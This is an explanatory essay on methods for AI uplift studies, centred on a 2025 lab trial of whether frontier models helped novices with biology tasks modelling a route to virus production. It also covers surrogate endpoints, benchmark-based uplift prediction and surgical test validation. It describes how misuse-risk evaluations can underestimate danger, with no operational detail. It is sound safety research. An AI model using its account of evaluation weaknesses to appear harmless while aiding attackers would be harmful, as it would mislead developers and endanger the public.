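# What AI Uplift Studies Can Learn from Clinical Trials, Education Research, Human Factors Testing and Security Exercises

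## What uplift studies are and which older methods they borrow

An uplift study is an experiment, usually randomized, that compares people's performance on a task with and without access to an AI system. Researchers have run such experiments on programming, legal work, customer service and medicine. In AI safety, the task usually represents a step towards causing serious harm, often with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers and governments use the results to judge how strong a model's safeguards need to be.

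Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from AI as uplift, while the UK's AI Safety Institute has reserved the term for help to people who intend harm. OpenAI has applied it to differences between model versions, which involve no human performance. The word also implies a gain, but some uplift studies find none, which is why *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls it a misnomer.

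Testing people is slow, and developers already test models directly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. But by early 2025, results on biology benchmarks were no longer reassuring. According to METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That score doesn't show whether a beginner could get the same knowledge from the model and use it in a laboratory.

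Designers of uplift studies borrow from five older kinds of test, each developed to inform a different decision. Clinical trials help regulators and doctors decide whether a treatment does patients more good than harm. Education trials help schools decide whether to adopt a method or tool and how to use it. The Education Endowment Foundation gives that reason in *EEF launches three landmark studies* for its planned trials of AI tools in English secondary schools. Simulation-based assessment, used in surgery and aviation, helps examiners decide whether someone is competent to practise. Makers of medical devices watch typical users handle a device to decide whether it is safe for them to use. Security exercises set defenders against a team playing the enemy to help commanders decide whether a plan or defence will work.

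### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and paid them to work alone on a set of biology tasks for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. At publication, the trial was the largest and longest of its kind in a physical laboratory.

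An independent statistician randomly assigned each participant to one of two groups. Randomization leaves the spread of talent, patience and prior knowledge across the groups to chance. If the organizers treat both groups alike in everything except AI access, then only AI access or chance can explain a large difference in performance.

The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, videos and textbooks, and could read discussion forums without posting, but network filters blocked AI tools. The other 77 had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally catch dangerous requests switched off. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before the assignment. The comparison with the open internet, rather than with no resources, is deliberate. Anthropic, which has used the same comparison in its own trials,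 explains that the internet is the most easily accessible alternative, so what matters is how much a model adds to it.

Participants knew which group they were in because they could tell whether they were using a chatbot. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed them across groups before passing them on for scoring by scientists who did not know which group each sample came from.

An endpoint is the outcome that a trial measures, and the trial's main conclusion rests on the primary endpoint. Active Site scored each task by testing whether a submitted sample met a threshold for the health of cells, the correctness of a DNA sequence or the quantity of a harmless virus. These three core tasks together model the route from a genetic sequence to a virus, and failure at any one would block that route. The primary endpoint was success at all three.

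Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) reached it, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Dividing the first share by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79. ("Risk" is the medical term for the chance of an event, which here is success.) A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Across many trials, about 95% of intervals computed this way should contain the true ratio. AI access could therefore have cut a novice's chance of success to about a quarter, multiplied it by more than two and a half, or had an effect anywhere in between.

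Other parts of the data suggest a small benefit. People with AI got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a model they chose afterwards, and estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the control group's. The range around that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, also includes 1, which would mean no effect.

### Why 153 people were too few

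Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 people per group for 90% power. They based this calculation on guesses about how many novices would succeed, which turned out to be far too high. The table compares the assumed success rates with the observed ones, which Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists by task.

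| Outcome | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with AI | Observed, internet only | Observed, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three (primary endpoint) | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The assumption for unaided cell culture was about right. The other two tasks made the endpoint too hard to reach, because the success rate for all three tasks together cannot exceed the rate for the hardest one.

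When the endpoint is yes-or-no and few people succeed, the amount of information depends mostly on the number of successes, and this trial had nine. Two more in the AI group would have moved the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Hong and colleagues later calculated that, at the control group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (roughly 12% of the AI group succeeding) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the usual formula, the trial would have needed around 440 people in each group to have 90% power to detect a doubling.

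Many others made the same mistake as the planners. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict them. The median forecast was a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

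Four successes out of 77 are hard to reconcile with a true success rate above about 13%, so the result counts against both the forecast of 27% and the 40% in the plan. Most novices given mid-2025 models and eight weeks failed, but the trial was too weak to show how much the models changed their chances proportionally. This uncertainty matters more than it would in medicine, where an inconclusive trial usually leaves a drug unapproved, so any error is on the side of caution. A developer who reads an inconclusive uplift study as negative risks treating a dangerous model as safe.

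### Everyone randomized, or only those who stayed

Twenty-five of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. The main analysis kept them in their randomly assigned groups and counted them as not finishing. A second analysis covered only the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 64 from each group.

Trialists generally trust an analysis that includes everyone who was randomized, because people who stay differ from people who leave, and the treatment may affect who stays. If researchers drop the people who left, they can no longer rely on randomization to make the groups alike. The full analysis estimates the effect of being offered AI, whether or not people used it well.

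The choice made no difference for the primary endpoint, but it did for cell culture. Among everyone randomized, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded, with a p-value of 0.059. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if AI made no difference; many fields treat anything under 0.05 as significant.) Among those who stayed, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, with a p-value of 0.025. The p-value fell below 0.05 even though the risk ratio hardly changed, from 1.25 to 1.28. Cell culture was also one of several secondary outcomes, tested without correction for their number. Together, the two analyses make a real benefit in cell culture plausible but don't prove it.

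If AI keeps some people going who would otherwise give up, the second analysis removes that part of its effect by counting only the people who stayed. This is a problem even when the worry is about attackers, though the analysis may seem to suit them because they presumably persist.

### Four kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Social scientists in the tradition of the psychologist Donald Campbell divide it into four kinds.

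Construct validity concerns whether the tasks, the treatment and the comparison correspond to what the researchers mean to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that in a 2026 study of on-screen biology tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Active Site's result was very different. The likelier explanation is that answering questions about laboratory work and doing it are different constructs, so a measure of the first would be a very inaccurate measure of the second. Newer models are a less likely explanation. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 among the models in the on-screen study, and Active Site's participants had access to the same ones.

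Internal validity concerns whether AI access caused the difference between the groups. A common threat is that control participants use AI anyway. In Active Site's study, four of the 76 control participants admitted to occasionally getting help from AI tools. Hong and colleagues repeated the analysis without those four and reached the same conclusions.

External validity is whether an effect found with these people, models and setting would appear elsewhere. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and this probably led the trial to overstate what novices could do. Participants' limited use of AI may have had the opposite effect, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to look at. The models also date from mid-2025. METR counts four new frontier models launched while the trial ran, and *Why didn't LLMs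 uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) attributes part of the failure to wrong advice from the models of that time. The 5.2% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model released in late 2026.

Statistical conclusion validity is about whether the data support the claim drawn from them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices used a pre-launch version of the Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, another AI model, to draft plans on paper. The report acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and that the data contain a large outlier, but still concludes that neither model offers novices material help. Twenty participants are too few to support that conclusion, and failing to detect a difference is a much weaker finding than showing there is none. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 also cannot by itself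 show how much either model improves on the internet alone, though it may help with the narrower decision of whether releasing Beam adds anything to what people can already get.

### What practitioners find hard

Much of what researchers know about running these studies is unpublished, because of commercial secrecy or because the details could help an attacker. Paskov and colleagues, a team led from RAND, therefore interviewed 16 people in July and August 2025 who had run uplift studies or were running one, out of 53 they had approached. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company, so the findings mostly reflect experience at universities and independent institutes.

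From the interviews Paskov and colleagues drew nine problems and graded each by how far older trial practice already deals with it:

- Familiar, with standard remedies that still largely work: choosing tasks that represent the real activity, recruiting the right people, documenting the study, and interpreting a result beyond its own model and date.
- Familiar, but poorly solved by the standard remedies: choosing a control condition, allowing for differences in people's skill with AI, keeping the groups from influencing each other, and separating the effect of AI from the effect of expecting it to help.
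- New with language models: keeping the treatment the same from start to finish.

Borrowed methods in the middle group mislead most easily because they look as though they should work. One practitioner compared the risk of cheating with that in a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably have no way to get the drug, but a person in an internet-only group can open a chatbot on a phone. A control condition without AI is also becoming less realistic, because AI is now built into search engines and office software and fewer and fewer people are ever without it.

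The new problem is that a developer can change a model or its safety filters overnight without telling anyone, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial. One interviewee saw the same model start refusing requests it had previously carried out. If participants use different versions at the same time, the comparison within the trial becomes less fair. If everyone with access switches together, the comparison can stay fair, but the estimate then describes a changing mix of systems. This happened in Active Site's trial, where the AI group gained access to GPT-5 in August, about two weeks before the trial ended.

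Paskov and colleagues present their grading as structured judgment. Two of them graded independently, and a third settled disagreements. Some of the grading is open to dispute. They place recruitment among the problems that standard remedies largely handle, but they also report that the people of most interest in misuse studies cannot be recruited at all, which no standard remedy fixes.

They also left out statistical conclusion validity, reasoning that the practitioners' difficulties lay in defining and generalizing effects, not in estimating them. This is a little awkward because the interviews took place while Active Site's participants were still in the laboratory, and low power turned out to be that trial's main weakness. Shen Zhou Hong is an author of both papers.

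### The 2026 guidelines

Kelly and colleagues keep all four kinds of validity, add a fifth principle for transparency and repeatability, and turn them into 33 guidelines. Many are standard trial practice, such as registering the plan in advance, choosing a single primary outcome, blinding the people who score the work, and including everyone randomized in the main analysis. Others are specific to AI. Researchers should keep the model version fixed, log who actually used AI, measure participants' skill with it before assigning them to groups, and give both groups the same interface apart from the AI itself. The transparency principle has four levels, which are disclosing what was done, sharing data, having outsiders verify it, and repeating the work. The strength of a study's claims should rise with the level it reaches.

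Active Site's trial does well on much of this list, but it departs from the guidelines on the threshold for evidence. Kelly and colleagues want a p-value below 0.005 for any new claim that AI has an effect, arguing that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. Neither of the cell culture results comes close to meeting that threshold. Under Active Site's original assumptions, a two-sided test at this threshold would also have needed nearly twice as many participants, in a trial that by METR's account already cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year.

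False positives may not be the most serious error in misuse studies. A strict threshold makes it harder to conclude that a model helps attackers, and a developer could take the lack of that conclusion as reassurance. Another of the guidelines, on equivalence testing, is better suited to release decisions. In equivalence testing, researchers specify in advance the largest effect they would consider harmless, then must show that the true effect is smaller. Active Site's primary result would fail such a test if the limit were a doubling of success, because its interval extends to 2.62.

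Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that small teams may lack the resources to do all this, and that nobody has yet checked whether studies that follow the guidelines are better than those that don't.

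## Surrogate endpoints: when a measurable outcome can stand in for harm

An uplift study could follow all 33 of Kelly and colleagues' guidelines and still mislead, because it measures success at a harmless task when the outcome that matters is an attack. Success at the task is a surrogate endpoint, a measurable outcome that researchers use in place of the one that matters. Medical researchers use surrogates because deaths and relapses take years to accumulate, and some surrogates have failed badly.

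### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so they seemed likely to save lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored a large trial to find out whether they did.

The trial enrolled patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a registry entry, adds that 27 centres began randomizing patients in June 1987, and that neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting a drug or a placebo. Before randomization, doctors tried the drugs openly on each patient and kept only those who responded, so everyone in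 the comparison had already improved on the surrogate.

In April 1989 the organizers stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because more patients were dying on them than on placebo. In the final count, after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%) (Journal Watch, 1991). The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.4. Two-thirds of the deaths came from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

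Extra heartbeats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them, but it was a mistake to infer that the drugs would prevent deaths. A developer reasons in much the same way if it argues that people who can complete a laboratory task are more dangerous than people who can't, that its model doesn't help anyone complete the task, and that the model therefore makes nobody more dangerous.

Doctors have drawn overly broad conclusions from the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes them for avoiding flecainide in many heart conditions that the trial never covered. A surrogate's success or failure with one treatment in one group of patients may not carry over to other treatments or patients.

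### How surrogates fail

Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials*, sorted the failures into four patterns. Each has a plausible counterpart in an uplift study:

- The surrogate accompanies the disease but plays no part in causing the outcome, so changing it achieves nothing. A model might make written attack plans read more professionally, and graders might reward the polish, without the plans being any more likely to work.
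- The disease leads to the outcome by several paths, and the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate. A model might get people past the obstacle that a task measures and leave every other obstacle in place.
- The treatment works by a path that bypasses the surrogate. A model might help an attacker find money, suppliers or accomplices, and a task in a fully equipped laboratory would register none of this.
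- The treatment has effects of its own, unrelated to the disease. A model might make its users overconfident, or leave a record of their questions that leads the police to them.

The arrhythmia drugs were probably toxic themselves, though the trial didn't establish how they killed patients. For a developer choosing safeguards, the most worrying case is AI help that increases harm in a way the surrogate doesn't measure, because the study then underestimates the danger.

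### Prentice's criteria and the trial-level test

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal standard in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* explains it, a test for an effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials* breaks the standard into four conditions:

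1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The true outcome depends on the surrogate.
4. Among people with the same surrogate result, the treatment makes no further difference to the true outcome.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give it as P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), where T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. In an uplift study, it would mean that people who passed the task were equally likely to go on to cause harm whether or not they had used a chatbot. That is doubtful, since someone who passed without one may understand the work better and be more able to cope with later surprises.

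*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 guideline, describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. The fourth condition requires evidence that no effect remains after accounting for the surrogate, which a small trial can't supply. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* describes another difficulty, which is that the surrogate and the outcome can share causes. A dexterous person is more likely both to reach an early milestone and to finish the job, so the two are correlated even if reaching the milestone doesn't help the person finish.

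Later statisticians compared whole trials instead of patients. In this method, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the true outcome in each of many randomized trials, then plot each trial as a point. The squared correlation between the two effects, R², is the share of the variation in effects on the true outcome that a straight line can predict from effects on the surrogate. An R² near 1 indicates strong trial-level surrogacy. When R² is near 0, researchers can predict almost nothing about a new treatment's effect on the true outcome from its effect on the surrogate.

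A surrogate can predict how individual patients will fare without predicting how well a treatment will work. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from women who took drugs for breast cancer before surgery. Those with no cancer left in the tissue surgeons removed relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, the trial-level R² was 0.03, so drugs that cleared the cancer from more women did not predictably keep more of them free of relapse. Another breast cancer surrogate, survival without relapse, was a better stand-in for survival, with an R² of 0.85 across eight trials.

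Buyse and colleagues offer several explanations for the first result. The drugs may affect survival directly, or healthier patients may do better on both measures whatever the treatment. Doctors also treat a patient more aggressively when the surrogate shows that the first drugs have failed, which can close the gap in survival between a good drug and a poor one. Similarly, an attacker who fails at one step can try another approach or find help, so a large effect on the step may lead to only a small effect on the attack.

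The worst case is what statisticians call the surrogate paradox: the treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Suppose suppressing extra heartbeats had saved one patient in a hundred. The arrhythmia drugs would then have had to kill about six in a hundred in other ways to produce the nearly five excess deaths per hundred that the trial found.

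It may seem that a surrogate that satisfies Prentice in every trial must also do well at the trial level, or the reverse. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, proves that neither follows, and two simple cases show why:

- In every trial, the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, as Prentice requires. But a higher surrogate raises the outcome in half of the trials and lowers it in the other half. The effect of a new treatment on the surrogate then gives no clue as to whether the treatment will do good or harm.
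- Every treatment raises the surrogate and the outcome by exactly the same amount, but by separate mechanisms. The trial-level R² is 1. Prentice's fourth condition fails, because two people with the same surrogate result still differ in outcome if only one had the treatment.

Decisions about a new AI model depend on the trial-level question, because the new model is a new treatment.

### What noise does to the evidence

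Researchers never see true effects, only estimates from limited samples, and noise in the estimates makes a good surrogate look poor. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, wants to know when a company can release a change to an AI product on the strength of offline tests, without an experiment on users. His result applies to any surrogate. The reliability of a set of estimated effects is the share of their variance that reflects real differences and not sampling noise. If the noise in the two sets of estimates is independent, then:

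observed R² = reliability of surrogate effects × reliability of outcome effects × true R²

His example is an AI customer support agent. Across changes to the agent, the true effects on the offline score have a variance of 4 and noise adds 1, so the reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. The outcome is the share of customers whose problem the agent solves. For effects on this outcome, the true variance and the noise variance are both 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the company will observe 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and may discard a surrogate that predicts most of the variation. It can correct for this by estimating the noise from the sample sizes and subtracting it from the observed variances. In Schultzberg's simulations with 200 past changes, this correction removed most of the error.

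He also tried the method on experiments by Upworthy, a news site that had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article. An AI model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was clicks. Across 183 headline changes, the reliabilities were high (0.93 and 0.74), so noise could not have hidden much of a relationship, yet the corrected R² was 0.023. Under the fitted rule, the site could adopt a new headline without an experiment only if its clarity score rose by 134 points, on a scale that ends at 100. Clarity is a poor match for clicks, so this is weak evidence against better-chosen surrogates, but it shows that a precise measure can be a useless predictor.

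Pooling unlike cases can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. Schultzberg constructs an example with two classes of change. The R² between the two measures is zero within each class but 0.81 when the classes are pooled, because one class scores higher on both measures. Pooling biology and cyberattack studies could likewise produce a strong correlation that is absent within each field.

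### From benchmark to harm

The case for using benchmarks to judge misuse risk assumes that a model's benchmark score predicts people's success at a task with the model's help, and that success at the task predicts real harm.

Researchers can test the first link by running trials with several models on safe tasks and checking whether higher-scoring models have larger effects. So far the evidence is discouraging but thin. Active Site's trial found no clear gain on the core tasks from models that beat experts on biology benchmarks. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in expert vocabulary, and that an expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question where a novice can't. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, the control group grew more confident that AI would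 have helped them, while the AI group grew less confident that it did. However many people take part, a single trial gives only one data point for comparing benchmark scores with effects across trials.

Grading errors can also distort this link when the endpoint is a written answer. In another of Schultzberg's examples, an AI grader correctly marks 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones. If its accuracy on good answers is three percentage points lower in the treated group, a true gain of 2 points can appear as a loss of 0.25 points. Adding questions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias. Active Site avoided the problem by scoring physical samples.

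The second link can't be tested this way. A trial-level R² requires an effect on the true outcome from every trial, so researchers would have to randomize people to AI access and count the attacks, which nobody can do. Data on real attacks can't replace these trials, because nobody randomizes attackers and because attacks are so rare that almost any two groups would have none. In Schultzberg's formula, the reliability of the outcome effects approaches zero as the harm becomes rarer, and so does the observed R², whatever the true value. Subtracting the noise doesn't fix the estimate, because almost nothing is left.

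Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) face the same obstacle in cardiology in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*. They ask whether researchers can use an AI model's predictions of heart failure, made from electrical recordings before and after treatment, instead of waiting years to observe heart failure itself. Researchers can test some of the assumptions behind this, such as whether an old recording adds anything to a new one. But without observed outcomes, they can't test surrogacy, the assumption that whatever the treatment does to the heart will show up in the recording, however accurately the AI predicts heart failure in untreated patients. They have to know that from the biology. Where that knowledge is missing, Dean and colleagues correct the estimate with a small number of real outcomes, which researchers studying catastrophic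 misuse can't collect.

If an attack truly requires a certain step, the share of people who could carry out the attack can't exceed the share who can pass the step. Even without outcome data, a low pass rate therefore limits the possible danger from people like the participants, with the same models and resources, but a high pass rate proves little about harm. The limit doesn't hold if there is a way around the step, which only subject experts can judge. Examiners who extrapolate from a simulated task to a real one also rely partly on expert judgment, but they can later check that judgment against real performance.

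### Validating proxy tasks by similarity

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose safe "proxy tasks" that predict performance on dangerous ones. Researchers would score each task on characteristics such as its complexity, the kind of knowledge it needs and how easily others could detect it, and combine the scores into an index of similarity. The paper's example uses 18 characteristics. Researchers would then measure uplift on pairs of tasks to find out how similar two tasks must be for one to predict the other. They would use that relationship to judge a proxy for a task that nobody can safely run.

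The paper's standard for a good proxy is unclear. The main text suggests an R² above 0.25, but the appendix recommends a correlation of 0.25, which is an R² of about 0.06 and would leave 94% of the variation unexplained.

In their worked example, Vaccaro and colleagues compare a harmless biology design task with planning how to acquire dangerous materials. They calculate an 88% probability that the harmless task is a valid proxy, based on the tasks' similarity of 0.78. They say they assumed the two numbers that convert similarity into probability, so the example shows how the calculation works but isn't evidence that similarity predicts validity. With those numbers, even a task with a similarity of zero would have a 68% probability of being a valid proxy.

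Researchers could replace the assumed numbers with real data, but this would take many measurements. To decide whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on another, they would need to measure both tasks for several models. Thirty pairs of tasks with ten models each would take 600 measurements. All of them would come from tasks safe enough to run, so researchers would still have to assume that similarity between tasks predicts uplift in the same way when one task is dangerous. Medicine gives reason to doubt this, since extra heartbeats and fatal rhythms are both electrical disturbances of the heart, yet a drug could suppress one while causing the other.

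The proposal is more useful for ruling proxies out. If uplift on one safe laboratory task doesn't predict uplift on another that experts consider nearly identical, developers have little reason to trust either task as a guide to anything less similar.

### Predicting uplift from benchmarks

To avoid a new human trial for every model, Vaccaro and colleagues also propose to predict uplift from benchmark scores. They define uplift, U, as performance with AI divided by performance without it, and would fit a regression to past studies:

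U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is the change in uplift associated with a one-point change in that score. Developers would then run human trials only as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift crossed a threshold.

There is very little data to fit it to. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of help with harmful tasks, but only five report ratios. Those five give nine ratios, from 0.94 to 2.5, for outcomes as different as plan quality and answer accuracy. In two of Anthropic's studies, the ratio rises from weaker models to stronger ones, as the proposal requires. But the study in Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a ratio of 2.1 for drafting plans, and a later study of the same kind of task found 1.5 for that model. Apparently, results for one model can differ between studies about as much as results for different models do.

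The usual formula for detecting a correlation gives a rough estimate of how many trials the regression would need. If a single benchmark truly accounted for 60% of the variation in uplift between models, and uplift were measured perfectly, 11 trials would give an 80% chance of detecting the relationship at the 5% level. Real trials are far noisier. Even if all the spread among the nine published ratios is genuine, a trial as imprecise as Active Site's would have a reliability of only about 0.2 on a logarithmic scale. The observed R² would then be about 0.12, and the number of trials needed would rise to a little over 60. At METR's figure of $1.9 million for Active Site's trial, testing one benchmark in one field would cost about $120 million.

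Even then, researchers would know only that a relationship exists. To base decisions on it, they need to know its size, which takes more data. Schultzberg simulated a release rule meant to keep wrong releases to 5%, using a surrogate with a true R² of 0.6. When he fitted the rule to 100 past changes, it exceeded its limit in 20% of simulations. With 400 past changes, it did so in 6%.

A regression based on older AI models may also not hold for new ones, because it describes only the treatments that went into it. In advanced colorectal cancer, ten trials of older drugs gave an R² of 0.98 between effects on tumour growth and effects on survival. A later analysis of 22 trials, with nearly ten times as many patients, gave 0.46 (interval 0.24 to 0.68). To explain the drop, Buyse and colleagues point to new treatments that had become available to patients whose cancer had progressed. AI models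 and the ways people use them change much faster than cancer drugs. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together as models improve, so it would be hard to tell from a regression with several benchmarks which of them matters.

The plan to reserve human trials for high predictions would make such a change harder to notice, because developers who test only the models that look dangerous never learn whether the others are safe. Schultzberg's answer to the equivalent problem is to also test a random sample of the apparently safe cases. Vaccaro and colleagues' spot checks could serve this purpose if developers chose them at random.

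The ratio is unreliable when few people succeed. If nobody in the control group succeeds, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has created a new capability. At Active Site's control success rate of 6.6%, a control group of ten would have no successes about half the time. One lucky success in the AI group would then trigger the warning.

### Partial progress in the Active Site trial

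A less ambitious surrogate is progress within the same task. If few people finish, researchers can record how far the others got, which gives them far more information per participant. Hong and colleagues split four of their five tasks into a total of 22 steps and counted the people who reached each one. The AI group was ahead at every step except the last step of molecular cloning.

The figure of 21 is less conclusive than it sounds. Everyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a group in which more people start a task will tend to stay ahead at every later step. The 22 steps are therefore closer to four pieces of evidence, and even those four come from the same people. Using a statistical model that allows for the order of the steps, Hong and colleagues estimated the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

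Before the trial, the researchers also chose one milestone for each task as a measure of partial success. The table compares the risk ratio for reaching that milestone with the risk ratio for completing the task.

| Task | Milestone, internet only | Milestone, with AI | Milestone ratio | Completion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 23.7% | 28.6% | 1.21 | 0.85 |
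| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% | 0.99 | 1.54 |
| RNA quantification | 9.2% | 18.2% | 1.97 | 1.58 |

In two of the four tasks, the milestone and completion ratios fall on opposite sides of 1. Treating the tasks as separate trials gives an R² below 0.1, but four points can't establish or rule out a relationship, and all eight confidence intervals include 1. The virus production milestone has a more basic flaw. Fourteen people in the AI group completed the task but only ten reached its milestone, so at least four succeeded without reaching the supposed halfway point.

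Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually, in which case the trial ended too soon. The cell culture results fit this explanation, since the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average and in fewer attempts. The cloning results fit a different explanation, that AI helps people through the early steps but leaves them stuck at the same later step. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the control group but was no quicker to ask for the right ones, because the models often gave wrong answers. People who pass an early obstacle only with AI's help may also be weaker than those who would have passed it alone, and so less likely to finish.

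A longer trial could separate these explanations. If lack of time was the problem, the AI group should complete more tasks than the control group after the eighth week. If wrong answers were the problem, more weeks with the same models would help little, but better models could turn the early lead into completed tasks. Partial progress with mid-2025 models is therefore a reason to repeat the trial with newer ones, even though nobody has yet shown that partial progress predicts completion.

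## Validity arguments for simulated tasks in medicine and aviation

Surgeons and pilots also take tests on safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. But their examiners can later watch the same people operate or fly, so medicine and aviation have some experience of when to trust these tests.

Specialists in testing call the reasoning from a score to a decision a validity argument. It is a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, describe a version by the psychometrician Michael Kane that has four:

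- **Scoring:** the score captures what the person did. Evidence includes sensible scoring rules, trained raters, and agreement between scores given live and from video.
- **Generalization:** the score reflects how the person would do on all the tasks the test could have set. This takes enough tasks of enough variety, and scores that stay stable across tasks and raters.
- **Extrapolation:** performance in the test reflects performance in real life. The best evidence is a correlation with results from real practice, such as supervisors' ratings or patients' complications.
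- **Decision:** the result is a sound basis for acting. Evidence includes a pass mark that sorts people correctly, and signs that the resulting decisions do more good than harm.

A test can support one decision and fail to support another. Cook and Hatala examine a checklist for lumbar puncture, in which a doctor inserts a needle into the lower back to collect spinal fluid. They judge the evidence good enough to let a trainee who passes on a physical model try the procedure on a patient under supervision, but not to certify a neurologist to work alone. Similarly, an uplift study may justify a larger trial but not the release of an AI model.

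Cook and Hatala advise researchers to write down their assumptions in advance and test the most doubtful ones first, but many test the easy ones instead. Of 417 studies of simulation-based tests, 73% compared experts with novices, and 45% of those offered no other evidence of validity. Such comparisons prove little, because experts are also better at many things the test isn't meant to measure. A test meant to measure stitching would still favour experienced surgeons if it actually measured sterile technique. By the same logic, if virologists outscored students on a stand-in task, that would barely support using the task to judge misuse risk, but if they didn't, that would be strong evidence against using it.

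### The Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery examination

In laparoscopic surgery, surgeons operate through small cuts and watch their instruments on a screen. American trainees in general surgery must pass an exam in its fundamentals to become certified. The exam has a knowledge test and five practical tasks in a training box: moving pegs, cutting out a pattern, placing a loop of thread, and stitching with each of two kinds of knot. *A Joint Statement from SAGES and the ABS Advocating FLS Certification* (Seymour, Nepomnayshy and colleagues, 2025) describes the exam as preparation for taking part safely in operations and warns against treating it as a test of mastery.

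Zendejas, Ruparel and Cook (2015), in *Validity evidence for the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS) program*, reviewed 23 studies of the examination with 1,280 participants. They found only two that trained the raters and checked their accuracy against video.

Reliability is the usual measure of generalization, and here it applies to people's scores instead of estimated effects. Three studies estimated it across raters, tasks or repeated attempts, and every estimate was at least 0.77. The choice of tasks has weaker support. Five expert surgeons agreed on the original set, but nobody described how they reached agreement, and in several studies scores on the loop task did not distinguish experienced surgeons from beginners.

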